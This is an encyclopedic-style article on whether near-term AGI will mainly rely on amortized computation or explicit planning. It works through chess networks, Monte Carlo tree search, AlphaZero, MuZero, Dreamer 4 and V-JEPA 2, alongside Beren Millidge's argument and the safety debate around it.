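# Will near-term AGI rely on amortized computation or on explicit planning?

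## What amortized computation and explicit planning are

Amortized computation and explicit planning are two ways an artificial system can reach an answer or choose an action. A system that relies on amortized computation applies a function it learned in advance, so most of the computation needed to find solutions happens during training and each later use takes little. A system that plans explicitly generates candidate actions when it is used, predicts what each would lead to, and chooses by comparing the predictions. Both methods have long histories in game playing, robotics and statistics. AI safety researchers also ask which of the two the first artificial general intelligence (AGI) will mainly rely on, because the answer affects how such a system would behave in situations unlike its training.

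### One chess position, two answers

A small neural network, playing White against a human, reached a position with more than one forced win. Moving a knight to h6 gave check and led to checkmate in three moves. Moving a knight to d6 also gave check, but the mate took five. A chess engine such as Stockfish searches a position like this by trying moves, replies and further moves. When it finds a forced mate, it reports how many moves away the mate is, which distinguishes the short win from the long one.

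The network played the long one. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, had trained it to predict Stockfish's estimate of the winning chances after any given move. Both knight moves fell into the top bracket of that estimate, so the network's output rated them equally. The network also couldn't commit to the five-move mate, because it received only the current board and kept no record of its earlier moves. On the next turn it might start on a different win, and enough of these switches in a row can turn a won game into a draw.

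### The definitions

Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, supplies a notation that covers both cases. Let $x$ be a problem, $y$ a candidate answer, and $f(y;x)$ the cost of giving that answer to that problem. Solving the problem afresh means finding

$$y^{\star}(x) \in \arg\min_{y} f(y;x).$$

For an agent that acts over time, the cost is the negative of the return, the total reward that follows an action. Explicit planning then picks the action with the highest predicted return:

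$$a^{\star}(s) = \arg\max_{a}\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat p}\left[r_0 + r_1 + \dots + r_H \mid s, a\right].$$

Here $s$ is the current situation, $a$ is a candidate action or sequence of actions, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $H$ is the number of steps the planner looks ahead. The world model $\hat p$ predicts what follows from an action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the model's predicted outcomes.

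Amortized computation starts from a collection of $N$ problems with their solutions. Training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ of a function $\hat y_\theta$ until its outputs come as close as possible to those solutions, by some measure of error $\ell$:

$$\hat\theta = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\left(\hat y_\theta(x_i),\, y^{\star}(x_i)\right).$$

The trained system then answers a new problem $x$ with $\hat y_{\hat\theta}(x)$, without further optimization. In the chess case, each $x_i$ was a board and a legal move, each solution was Stockfish's evaluation of that move, and $N$ was 15.3 billion. Both formulas contain a search for a best value, which the planner carries out over answers while it is in use and the amortized system carries out over parameters during training.

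Often there is no existing collection of solutions to train on. Amos therefore describes another way to train, which uses the cost function to score the network's proposed solutions and doesn't require correct answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and reward, has to use this kind of signal, because a reward measures how well an action turned out but doesn't identify the best action.

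"Amortization" generally means spreading out a cost. Amos traces its technical use to work from 2013 and 2014 on variational inference, a family of methods for approximating the probable hidden causes behind data. In one of his examples, a trained network solved a batch of 1,024 such problems in 0.4 milliseconds, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. But amortization can require a lot of computation up front. Labelling the chess network's training data took the equivalent of 8,864 days, or about 24 years, of Stockfish running on its own. The largest network that Ruoss and colleagues trained needs about 57 milliseconds per position, compared with 1.5 seconds for the Stockfish setup that supplied the labels. At those speeds, the network must evaluate roughly 520 million positions to save as much time as the labelling took, not counting the time spent training it.

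Beren Millidge brought the two terms into the debate about AGI in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation*, a post from the AI safety company Conjecture. He calls explicit planning "direct optimization." He points out that the two methods would produce different results even with unlimited computing power. The planner would find the best action for its objective, while the amortized system would learn the best possible summary of its training data, which might not contain a good solution to the problem.

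The boundary is less sharp than the formulas suggest, and a commentary on the post, *Beren’s “Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimisation”*, treats the two as ends of a spectrum. One reader objected there that a language model set to choose its most probable next word is also picking a maximum. It is, but it picks from the outputs of a learned function and never works out the consequences of its choice. The chess experiments include intermediate cases. Ruoss and colleagues trained one network to name Stockfish's preferred move. The one in the knight position scored each legal move separately, and a few lines of code played the move with the highest score. A third network scored whole positions, so the program had to try each legal move on an imaginary board before scoring the result, which is already a search one move deep.

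### How a tree search spends its effort

Chess has too many lines of play to search them all, so a planner needs a rule for choosing which to examine with limited computation. Many programs that combine search with neural networks use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) to make this choice. MCTS keeps a tree of positions and records, for each position, the number of visits and a running total of the values found below it. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of neural MCTS, divides each cycle of the search into selection, expansion, evaluation and backpropagation, which passes the result back up the tree.

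Suppose ten cycles have already run and the player has two moves to choose from. Values go from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win. Move A has 6 visits and a total value of 4, an average of 0.67. Move B has 4 visits and a total of 2, an average of 0.50. The classical selection rule, called UCT, takes this form in *Amplifying Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Focusing on the Unknown* (2024):

$$\text{UCT} = \frac{W}{N_c} + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln N_p}{N_c}}$$

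Here $W$ is the move's total value, $N_c$ is its number of visits, $N_p$ is the number of visits to the position above it, and $C$ is a constant, by default $\sqrt{2}$. The left-hand term is larger for moves that have done well, and the right-hand term is larger for moves that the search has visited less often. Move A scores 0.67 + 0.88 = 1.54 (the parts are rounded), and move B scores 0.50 + 1.07 = 1.57. The search therefore selects B, even though its average is lower.

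Below B, the program applies the same rule for each side in turn until it reaches a position with no stored continuations. Expansion adds the positions one move further on. Evaluation then estimates how good the new position is. Older programs did this by playing random moves to the end of the game, and neural ones use a value function, a learned estimate of how a situation will turn out. If the estimate is 0.2 because the opponent has a strong reply, backing up adds one visit to move B and 0.2 to its total value, so B now has 5 visits and an average of 0.44. After eleven cycles, A scores 1.56 and B scores 1.42, so the next cycle goes to A. When the budget runs out, the program usually plays the move with the most visits.

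The search built all these counts to make a single decision. But a trained network produced the 0.2 in one step, so a modern tree search includes amortized computation.

### Learning with and without a model

Reinforcement learning has older terms for nearly the same division: model-free and model-based. Model-free methods learn a policy (a function from situations to actions) or a value function, and use reward only to adjust it. Model-based methods have a model of what actions do, and typically plan with it at each step. Millidge's Conjecture post matches amortized optimization to model-free methods and direct optimization to model-based ones.

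The match fails when a developer uses the model only in training. Amos illustrates amortized control with a humanoid whose controller was trained with a model-based method. The finished controller maps joint positions and speeds directly to torques, so it is amortized by the definitions above.

Many practical systems are hybrids. Amos calls a model fully amortized if it never consults the cost function $f$ once training is over, and semi-amortized if it does consult $f$ while it answers, usually over several rounds. A simple semi-amortized model learns a starting guess $\hat y^0$ and then improves it by small steps in the direction that lowers the cost:

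$$\hat y^{t} = \hat y^{t-1} - \alpha \nabla_y f(\hat y^{t-1};x),$$

where $\alpha$ sets the size of the step. This resembles giving an ordinary solver a good first guess, with one difference: training takes the later steps into account, so the model learns the guess from which those particular steps do best. *Iterative Amortized Inference* proposes a newer class of models on the same lines, which refine a solution step by step as they take in small batches of data.

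Game programs can combine amortized computation with explicit planning. In AlphaZero, DeepMind's self-taught game player, one learned output suggests which moves the search should examine, and another estimates the result so that the search doesn't have to play the game to its end. A planner's results can also be used to train a network, as noted in the commentary on Millidge's post.

### Where search happens, and when

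A search can run in a program that people wrote, in text that a model produces, or in a network's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* (Schultz, Adamek and colleagues, 2024) describes the first two kinds of search, both built around the same model. The model was a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, trained on board games written as text. Given a position and a move, it could write out the resulting position, list the legal moves and estimate the chance of winning with each. In one version, a Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) program called the model repeatedly and stored the search tree in ordinary computer memory. This is programmed search, even though the program relied on the model for every prediction, including the rules of chess.

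For the other version, Schultz and colleagues turned search trees into text and trained the model to write such trees itself. In one example, the model initially favoured a move to d6. After writing out its three best candidates and looking one step further along each, it switched to a capture on g6, the only winning move. They call this internal search because no outside program runs it, but the name better suits search in a network's activations, where nobody can read the steps. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, studied the activations of Leela Chess Zero's policy network, detached from the engine's tree search. They found signs that the network uses information about future moves in some positions. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) describes the version under study as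 a 15-layer network that takes in one board position and outputs a probability for each legal move.

When search happens is a separate question from where it happens. The network that chose the slower mate ran no tree search during play, but every number in its training data came from a search. A program with hand-written rules for judging positions searches only during play. AlphaZero searches during both training and play. So the claim that a system "uses search" is ambiguous unless it specifies whether search was used to train the system, runs when the system is used, or both.

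### The parts of a current frontier system

The leading AI systems of late 2026 combine several components, and the two definitions apply to them one by one.

| Part | What it does | Where it belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained transformer | Predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from the text so far, with one pass through its layers for each token | Amortized computation |
| Reinforcement learning | Makes successful kinds of output more likely, by changing the weights | Trial and selection during training, which leaves behind an amortized policy |
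| Chain of thought | Produces intermediate text before the answer | Learned reasoning; also planning, where the text compares courses of action |
| Tools | Look things up, run code, call other software | Depends on the tool: a test checks a candidate answer, and a solver adds programmed search |
| Several agents at once | Work on a task in parallel, under a coordinating program or model | Programmed search if a program collects rival attempts and picks one; otherwise division of labour |

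Chain of thought is hard to classify. Schultz and colleagues describe it as planning within the model's text, and Millidge, in a footnote, calls it a very basic form of direct optimization. But each token comes from a single application of a learned function, and training has also shaped reasoning models' habit of considering one thing after another. How much planning there is depends on what the model writes. A model that writes out a long multiplication computes at the time of use but doesn't weigh alternatives. By contrast, a model that sketches two proofs, finds a gap in one and continues with the other has generated and compared candidates, even though no programmer wrote the procedure.

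### What "mainly" and "near-term AGI" mean

Near-term AGI means a system that can do most human cognitive work and is built within roughly the next ten years. People disagree on whether AGI must match an average worker or an expert, whether it must learn an unfamiliar job by itself, and whether a model with tools and a coordinating program counts as one system. The definition can affect the answer, because a learned function suits short tasks of familiar kinds, while months of unsupervised work on a new problem would probably require more planning.

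"Mainly" is just as vague. Millidge expects "a primarily amortized hybrid architecture" but does not say what "primarily" measures. It could refer to where the system's competence comes from, what share of inference compute (the computation spent in use) goes into generating and comparing candidates, or how much performance drops when someone removes a part.

Each of these classifies the chess system of Schultz and colleagues differently. With 100 simulations per move, the tree search calls the network about 100 times, while playing without search takes one call. Measured by share of compute, the system is almost all planning, although every step of that planning uses a learned function.

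Removing each part in turn suggests the opposite. Without search, the system lost 68 Elo points, a gap at which the stronger player scores about 60 percent. An MCTS program with the same 100 simulations, but with random play in place of the network, came out 1,435 points lower, which means losing practically every game. This comparison understates the value of search, since random play needs far more than 100 simulations to be informative. Search also helped more when it ran longer, adding 340 points to the network alone at 2,000 simulations. Even so, the network contributed most of the strength, while search used most of the computation.

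A third way to interpret the distinction is by where a system's competence came from. The network learned to judge chess moves from Stockfish's evaluations, which Stockfish produced by searching.

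## The case for a mainly amortized system

A system that learned from the results of a search doesn't have to search once it is in use. Beren Millidge expects the first AGI to get most of its answers this way. He argued this in his Conjecture post from about December 2022, before OpenAI and other developers released reasoning models. He concludes that a "primarily amortized hybrid architecture is most likely", so he also expects some planning during use, but he says he is "still highly uncertain".

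### Why Millidge expects amortization

One argument for amortization is that a learned function takes little compute to run. Amos writes that learned functions solve some problems many orders of magnitude faster than conventional solvers. If a system must make many small decisions, this is a good reason to use a trained network for most of them.

Amortization also turns a problem that researchers solve badly into one that they solve well. Existing algorithms often struggle to work out the best answer from scratch, especially in open-ended domains. Supervised learning, which fits a function to examples with known answers, is much more dependable. But somebody has to supply the answers, and Millidge regards this as the main difficulty. Image classifiers get them from human labels, and language models get them from the next word of existing text. Reinforcement learning has no such supply and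 relies on substitutes. One of these, the Bellman update, uses the system's own later estimate to correct its earlier one:

$$V(s) \leftarrow r + \gamma V(s')$$

Here $V$ is the value function, $r$ is the reward for moving from situation $s$ to situation $s'$, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. If the estimate for $s'$ is wrong, the network learns a wrong estimate for $s$ too.

Planning, meanwhile, works best in board games. A chess player has a few dozen legal moves, the rules determine what each one does, and both players see the whole board. With many more possible actions, the search tree becomes too wide. If outcomes depend on chance, the tree also needs a branch for each one. When part of the situation is hidden, the planner must keep track of all the states the world could be in and how probable each is. If actions are continuous, such as the force at a robot's joint,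 a tree search has no list of moves to branch on. A reply under the post adds that long plans fail even with a decent model, because small errors in prediction grow quickly. Practical planners deal with this by replanning at every step.

Millidge doesn't think all these obstacles are permanent. He suspects that continuous actions are harder only by a constant factor and that researchers haven't yet found the right algorithm. A planner can also avoid the widest trees by taking larger steps. One commenter on the post imagined a system in which a language model proposes a few abstract steps, a planner compares their likely outcomes, and the same procedure then fills in the details of the chosen step. If such systems work well, large action spaces will be a much weaker argument for amortization.

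The remaining premise is that people also seem to act mostly on learned responses, but to plan when a task is new and demanding.

### Dreamer 4: simulation in training, none in play

An agent can have a world model and still act without planning. *World Models* (2026), a survey, calls this approach background planning and describes it as amortizing planning into training. The best-known examples are the Dreamer agents. One of them, Dreamer 4, learned to find diamonds in the video game Minecraft (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025, *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*). This requires gathering materials, crafting a series of tools and digging, which takes experienced human players about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

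Minecraft has the kind of wide search tree that worries Millidge. Dreamer 4 acts 20 times a second, and each time it chooses one of 121 mouse movements and whether to press each of 23 keys, which makes about a billion possible combinations.

Training begins with the world model, using 2,541 hours of recorded human play. One network compresses each video frame into a code, and a transformer learns to predict the next frame's code from earlier frames and the player's actions. Hafner and colleagues then add outputs that, given one of 20 tasks, predict the player's next action and the reward. This gives the agent a policy that imitates people.

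The last phase, imagination training, improves this policy without any contact with the real game. Starting from a recorded situation, the policy chooses an action, the world model predicts the next frame, and the policy responds to that prediction. The reward output scores each imagined step, and a value function estimates what would follow after the imagined sequence ends. The two combine into a return $G_t$ for each step:

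$$G_t = r_t + \gamma c_t\left[v_t + \lambda\,(G_{t+1} - v_t)\right]$$

In this formula, $r_t$ is the predicted reward and $v_t$ is the value estimate. The factor $c_t$ is 0 if the episode has ended and 1 otherwise, $\gamma$ is 0.997, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the imagined future relative to the value estimate. At the final imagined step, the return is the value estimate.

The difference $G_t - v_t$, called the advantage, shows whether things went better or worse than the value function expected. Training sorts the imagined situations into a better group, where the advantage is zero or more, and a worse group, where it is negative. It then minimizes

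$$0.5\,L_{\text{worse}} - 0.5\,L_{\text{better}} + 0.3\,K.$$

Each $L$ is the log probability that the policy gives to the action it took, averaged over one group. Minimizing the expression therefore makes disappointing actions less likely and successful ones more likely. Hafner and colleagues weight the two groups equally, however many situations each contains. $K$ measures how far the policy has moved from the imitation policy, averaged over all the situations, and including it in the expression keeps the policy from straying too far. Only the policy and value outputs change in this phase, while the transformer stays fixed.

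During play, the agent processes each real frame with the same transformer and outputs an action. Although it learned much of its policy by simulated trial and error, the policy is amortized because the agent doesn't simulate the consequences of several actions and compare them before it acts.

In 1,000 test games of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90 percent of the time and an iron pickaxe 29 percent of the time. It found diamonds in 0.7 percent of games, and was the first agent to do so after learning only from recordings. A rival that Hafner and colleagues built on Gemma 3, a pretrained model for images and text, made the iron pickaxe in 11 percent of games. OpenAI's VPT, a 2022 agent that had imitated 270,000 hours of YouTube play, made sticks in 53 percent of games but got no further. Dreamer 4 also did better with imagination training than with imitation alone,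 and the gains were larger on the harder items.

But Dreamer 4 had help with the long-range plan, because a fixed sequence of prompts told it which task to attempt next during the tests. That help matters because rewards are discounted by a factor of 0.997 per step, so a reward 50 seconds away counts for only about 5 percent of its value, and one 20 minutes away for practically nothing. Hafner and colleagues leave the automatic discovery of subgoals to future research. Their result is good evidence that a learned policy can manage a minute or so of complicated action without lookahead, but it provides little evidence about whether one can replace a plan that covers hours.

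The method also depends on the quality of the world model. Dreamer 4's model has a memory of 9.6 seconds of play, and the items in its imagined inventory sometimes change for no reason. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) warns that such errors can add up over an imagined sequence and that a policy may learn to exploit them. A planner that used the same model during play would face the same errors.

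*NashDreamer* (2026) extends the approach to two-player games with hidden information, one of the settings where Millidge thinks planning takes the most computation. At each imagined step, its model predicts what each player would see and updates a separate record of what that player knows. Much of the reasoning about hidden states can therefore happen during training.

Agents with no world model had already played complex games well using a learned policy, without running a tree search during play. DeepMind's deep Q-network learned to play Atari games in the 2010s. In 2019, AlphaStar reached grandmaster level in StarCraft II, and OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2. The Dreamer agents, which do learn a world model, caught up on Atari with DreamerV2. *Edge General Intelligence Through World Models and Agentic AI* (2025) credits it as the first model-based agent to reach human level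 on a benchmark of 55 games.

### Large amounts of data and unfamiliar situations

Millidge acknowledges that amortized systems need a lot of data and are unreliable in situations far from their training data. He writes that a chess program using tree search needs only the rules and enough computation, whereas an amortized player has to see millions of games. A planner can also find a strategy unlike any it has used before, while an amortized agent depends on its network to generalize. He expects more data and computation to help, but with sharply diminishing returns.

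The need for data is less of a problem when the agent can practise in a world model. The Minecraft agents allow a rough comparison. A later version of VPT found diamonds after 194,000 hours of reinforcement learning in the game. Dreamer 3 found them after 1,400 hours and without human recordings, though simplified crafting commands made its task easier, and it is hard to tell how much of the difference came from them. Still, Dreamer 3 needed less experience and did not plan during play, so an amortized policy can share some of the data efficiency that Millidge credits to planners.

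Generalization is harder to assess. Hafner and colleagues trained one version of their world model on Minecraft video. They included the player's actions for the ordinary landscape, but not for two other regions with different blocks, colours and creatures. The model still learned what actions do in those regions. On two measures of image accuracy, it achieved 76 and 80 percent of the improvement seen in a model given all the actions. But in an earlier test, a model that had seen no video of one of those regions predicted it poorly, so the network's knowledge carried over only to places it had watched.

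Even on familiar tasks, a learned policy may choose a slightly worse action than the best one. In simulated robot control, *Iterative Amortized Policy Optimization* (2020) found that directly amortized policies came close to the optimum but sometimes missed it, while policies that refined their actions over several rounds could find it.

Two recent experiments suggest when planning at the time of use helps. *Train An Imaginative Agent* (2026) describes an agent that proposes an action, generates an image of the likely result and continues planning from that image. The gains carried over to four environments outside its training domain, and grew when the agent also learned to compare imagined futures. By contrast, *Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) found little gain for agents that had tutorials to follow. One of the planners tested there simulated each of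 three candidate actions three times before choosing. Perhaps the tutorials already contained what the simulations would have revealed. If so, planning is most useful for tasks that have no written instructions, which is also where Millidge expects a learned function to be weakest.

### The textbook from 2100

Suppose someone asks a future language model for a textbook from the year 2100 that explains how to solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. In a footnote, Millidge argues that this can't work, even in theory. Language models learn by reducing their average surprise at real text, which splits into two parts:

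$$-\sum_x p(x)\ln q_\theta(x) = H(p) + \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q_\theta)$$

Here $p(x)$ is the probability of a text $x$ in the training data and $q_\theta(x)$ is the probability the model gives it. $H(p)$ depends only on the data, so training can't change it. The other term is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities match the data's.

A perfectly trained model would therefore reproduce the distribution of what people had written by 2022. That writing includes only guesses about what a textbook from 2100 might contain, and a better model would imitate those guesses more accurately. It could produce a real solution only by generalizing in a way it wasn't trained to, and Millidge expects this to become less likely as models improve. He allows that there may be an intermediate stage where a model is capable enough to find the answer but doesn't yet model the data well enough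 to assign that answer the low probability it has in the data.

The argument holds for pure imitation, but developers have since used reinforcement learning on checkable answers. A model writes many solutions to a problem in mathematics or programming, a program checks them, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The ideal result is a model whose solutions pass the checks, even if no one has written them down before. AlphaZero's network had already improved in a similar way, by learning from the results of its own searches. An amortized system can therefore get past the limits of human text if its developers can produce and test new answers.

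The size of that improvement in the network itself is less certain. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord estimates from OpenAI's benchmark data that matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute typically takes 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. In the forum version, *How well does RL scale*, he attributes most of the gains from this training to longer chains of thought, with some improvement at a fixed length of answer. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* reports that more reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more reasoning steps into a single pass. Reasoning models therefore avoid the textbook argument partly by computing more on each use, which weakens Millidge's point that a learned function takes little compute to run.

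His own example also holds up better than the general argument. A program can test code or check a formal proof, but nobody has a program to tell whether a textbook solves alignment. Without a reliable check, training has to rely on human judgments and existing text, so the old limit largely applies again.

### Unlimited computing power and other objections

Millidge claims that the two methods would give different results even with unlimited computing power. A reader of the Conjecture post objected that this assumes the training data stay the same. In reinforcement learning, developers would use extra computation mainly to give the agent more experience. With no limit, the agent would try everything its exploration allowed, so its data would include the extreme solutions a planner would find, and the amortized agent would learn them too. The objection seems right if exploration reaches those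 solutions, which is hard to ensure in a large environment.

The objection matters for safety. Millidge thinks amortized systems are probably safer because their behaviour should stay close to their training data, which developers can choose. But if the data come from enormous amounts of trial and error, developers would have to find and remove the dangerous solutions, which the reader suspected would be as hard as keeping them out of a planner's search. Another commenter questioned whether anyone can predict how a system will behave far from its data, since nobody can list all the unfamiliar situations it might meet.

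A commenter also suggested a comparison that researchers can run on existing language models. The comparison uses a reward model, a network that estimates how much people would like an answer. Developers can use it to train a language model to give high-scoring answers at the first attempt, or they can leave the language model unchanged, have it write many answers and keep the one with the highest score. The first method amortizes the work of finding a good answer, while the second repeats it for every question. Both can make answers worse by optimizing an imperfect score too far. The commenter pointed to research in which this damage followed a differently shaped curve for each method, so the distinction has measurable effects even when the goal is identical.

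Someone else asked how to classify a system that solves a problem by writing a program. A language model could write the code from learned habit, and the code could then run an exhaustive search. Millidge's post discusses the possibility of search arising inside a network, but here that isn't necessary, because language models already write and run code. An AGI could use amortized computation for nearly everything and still write a planner when a task needed one.

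## The case for a planner built on a learned world model

Some researchers expect that a general agent will normally handle new situations by planning. No training set covers every situation such an agent will meet, and even Millidge concedes that learned responses are unreliable far from their training data. Knowledge of how the world works should carry over better, so an agent with a good world model could still compare its options in a place it had never seen. In *V-JEPA 2*, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025) hope that this ability will let machines take on unfamiliar tasks, as people do. Their co-author Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner, is the best-known supporter of this view.

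Another reason to use a planner is that predicting the result of a step is often much easier than finding the step that leads to a desired result, as AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in a 2020 post, *Can you get AGI from a Transformer?* Anyone who knows some calculus can work out what happens to an equation after differentiating both sides. But a function that maps any theorem directly to the first step of its proof seems, in Byrnes's words, "hopelessly complex to learn". A planner only has to learn to predict results, because it can try out steps until one works. It can also search for longer when a problem is hard, whereas a single pass through a network always takes the same number of computational steps.

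Byrnes acknowledges that a system can also learn the hard direction if it first runs its model on many cases and then trains a network on the results. He compares this to how AlphaZero works.

### How AlphaZero learns from its own searches

AlphaZero begins with the rules of a game and a network with random weights. For any position, the network outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program improves this network by playing against itself. Before each move, it runs 800 simulations of Monte Carlo tree search, using the network to evaluate each new position.

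The search scores each move by its average value plus a bonus for moves that look promising and have few visits. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, give the formula, with constants that they carried over from AlphaZero for board games:

$$\text{score}(a) = Q(a) + P(a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N(a)}\left(c_1 + \ln\frac{N + c_2 + 1}{c_2}\right)$$

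Here $Q(a)$ is the average value found below move $a$, $P(a)$ is the network's probability for the move, $N(a)$ is the number of visits to it, and $N$ is the number of visits to all moves from that position. The constants are $c_1 = 1.25$ and $c_2 = 19{,}652$, so the bracket stays close to 1.25 in a short search. The older UCT rule gives the same bonus to any two moves with the same number of visits. AlphaZero's bonus also depends on $P(a)$, so the search spends little time on a low-probability move unless its first visits go well.

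Suppose a position has two legal moves, A and B, and the network gives them probabilities of 80 and 20 percent. After 16 simulations, A has 9 visits and an average value of 0.40, while B has 7 visits and an average of 0.70. Move A scores 0.40 + 0.8 × 4/10 × 1.25 = 0.80. Move B scores 0.70 + 0.2 × 4/8 × 1.25 = 0.83, so the next simulation goes to B. If the two averages stayed the same for all 800 simulations, B would end up with about 88 percent of the visits, so the search would have reversed the network's ranking of the two moves.

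During training, the program picks its move at random in proportion to the visits, and adds some noise to the network's probabilities so that it tries unusual moves. Both sides play this way until the game ends. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, with the shares of visits $\pi$ and the final result $z$, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training adjusts the network's weights $\theta$ to minimize

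$$l = (z - v)^2 - \sum_a \pi(a)\ln p(a) + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term brings the predicted result $v$ closer to the real one. The second brings the network's move probabilities $p$ closer to the shares of visits. In the example, this term is 1.44 for the network's original probabilities and would fall to 0.37 if the network matched the search exactly. The last term penalizes large weights.

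The improved network then guides the next round of searches, and these supply better targets, so planning and amortized computation improve each other.

AlphaZero played 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours, on thousands of specialized chips. It overtook Stockfish after four hours of training and later played a 100-game match against it without a loss. It examined about 80,000 positions per second in chess, compared with Stockfish's 70 million. Silver and colleagues say AlphaZero could examine fewer positions because its network concentrated the search on promising moves. They also suggest that Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) copes well with a network's mistakes because it averages many estimates, so the errors tend to cancel out. Stockfish's search assumes the best reply at every turn, which can carry the largest error through to the final decision.

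The same algorithm also learned shogi and Go, so its learning method is general, but DeepMind trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that a network trained for chess can't play Go well. AlphaZero also depends on exact rules, which a household robot or an office assistant doesn't have.

### What MuZero changed

AlphaZero uses the rules to work out the position after each move, to list the legal moves, and to recognize the end of a game. MuZero, its successor, replaces all of this inside the search tree with a learned model, and receives a list of legal moves only for the real position in front of it. The model consists of three functions:

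$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad r^k, s^k = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad p^k, v^k = f(s^k).$$

The function $h$ turns the observations so far, such as recent frames from a video game, into a hidden state $s^0$, a list of numbers. The function $g$ takes a state and an imagined action $a^k$ and predicts the immediate reward $r^k$ and the next state. The function $f$ predicts the policy and value for any state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board position. The program can use these functions to grow a search tree in the usual way, without producing a picture of the positions in it.

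To train the model, Schrittwieser and colleagues take a stretch of recorded play and feed its actions into $g$ for five steps. They train the predicted rewards to match the real ones, the policies to match the shares of visits from the search, and the values to match the later results. The hidden states don't have to resemble anything in the game. Earlier models tried to reproduce whole images, which takes a lot of computation and uses much of the network's capacity on details that may not affect the decision.

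MuZero, which plans with a learned model, matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it in Go. Its median score on 57 Atari games was 2,041 percent of the human testers' level, compared with 1,921 percent for the best earlier agent, which learned without a model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) counts MuZero as a historic result because it showed that an agent can plan well without knowing the rules, using a model that doesn't predict images.

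In Go, the learned model also worked in much longer searches than those used in training. Training searches took about 0.1 seconds, yet MuZero played about as well as a version that searched with a perfect simulator when both had 10 seconds per move. In Atari, extra search helped only slightly and stopped helping at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the model was less accurate. MuZero also played well there with a single simulation, which amounts to using the policy alone. Schrittwieser and colleagues infer that training had already built the benefits of search into the policy.

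### LeCun's design and the V-JEPA 2 robots

LeCun's 2022 position paper, *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, lays out a design for a general planner. Its world model predicts how a situation will develop. A cost module scores how bad each predicted situation is, using fixed preferences that the designers build in and a critic that learns to estimate future costs. The actor proposes actions in one of two modes. In the reactive mode, it goes straight from the current situation to an action, which is amortized computation. In the planning mode, it proposes a sequence of actions, the world model predicts the outcome, the cost module scores it, and the actor revises the sequence to lower the cost. LeCun also proposes training the reactive mode on the results of planning, so that familiar skills no longer require planning. This is similar to AlphaZero's loop, but the agent would still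 plan whenever a task was new.

V-JEPA 2, which Meta released in 2025, tests part of this design on robots. JEPA stands for joint-embedding predictive architecture, a type of network that predicts a learned summary of the missing part of a scene instead of its pixels. The summary can include the path of a moving object and leave out the position of every leaf on a tree. Assran and colleagues first trained a network on more than a million hours of internet video to predict summaries of hidden parts of each clip. They then kept that network fixed and trained a second one to predict the summary of the next frame after a given movement of a robot arm, using less than 62 hours of video and a record of the arm's movements. The robot videos included failures and had no rewards or task descriptions.

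The robot receives its goal as a picture. At each step the planner looks for the movements $a_{1:T}$ that minimize

$$\mathcal{E}(a_{1:T}) = \lVert P(a_{1:T};\, s_k, z_k) - z_g \rVert_1,$$

where $z_k$ is the summary of the current camera image, $s_k$ is the state of the arm and gripper, $P$ is the predicted summary after $T$ movements, and $z_g$ is the summary of the goal picture. The bars mean the sum of the absolute differences. This distance takes the place of LeCun's cost module.

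A movement consists of seven continuous numbers, so the planner can't list all the options. It uses the cross-entropy method, which draws random movements from a bell curve, keeps the ones with the best predicted results, shifts the curve towards them and repeats. In one test, the planner drew 800 candidates in each of 10 rounds, or 8,000 for each real movement. The arm carries out the first movement of the plan, takes a new picture and plans again.

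Assran and colleagues compared this planner with Octo, a learned policy that imitates recorded movements and doesn't plan. Octo was trained on over a million robot recordings, then on the full collection that the 62 hours of video came from. They tested both systems on robots in two laboratories that didn't appear in that collection. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts, averaged over the two laboratories.

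| Task | Octo (learned policy) | V-JEPA 2 (planner) |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100 | 100 |
| Grasp a cup | 15 | 65 |
| Grasp a box | 0 | 25 |
| Reach while holding a cup | 15 | 75 |
| Reach while holding a box | 70 | 75 |
| Pick up and place a cup | 15 | 80 |
| Pick up and place a box | 10 | 65 |

With a small amount of robot data, a planner beat an imitator in an unfamiliar place, as supporters of planning would predict. But each percentage comes from only 20 attempts, and the two systems' vision was also trained differently, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from planning. For the hardest task, picking up and placing an object, people supplied pictures of two intermediate stages as well as the final goal, and the system switched from one to the next after a fixed number of steps. Dreamer 4 received similar help from its sequence of task prompts.

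A further test supports LeCun's preference for predicting summaries. V-JEPA 2 took 16 seconds to plan each movement. Cosmos, a model that generates video, took four minutes with a tenth as many samples, and it never completed the pick-and-place tasks. Even V-JEPA 2 is very slow for a robot, because the 18 movements of a pick-and-place attempt require almost five minutes of planning. Dreamer 4's policy chooses 20 actions per second.

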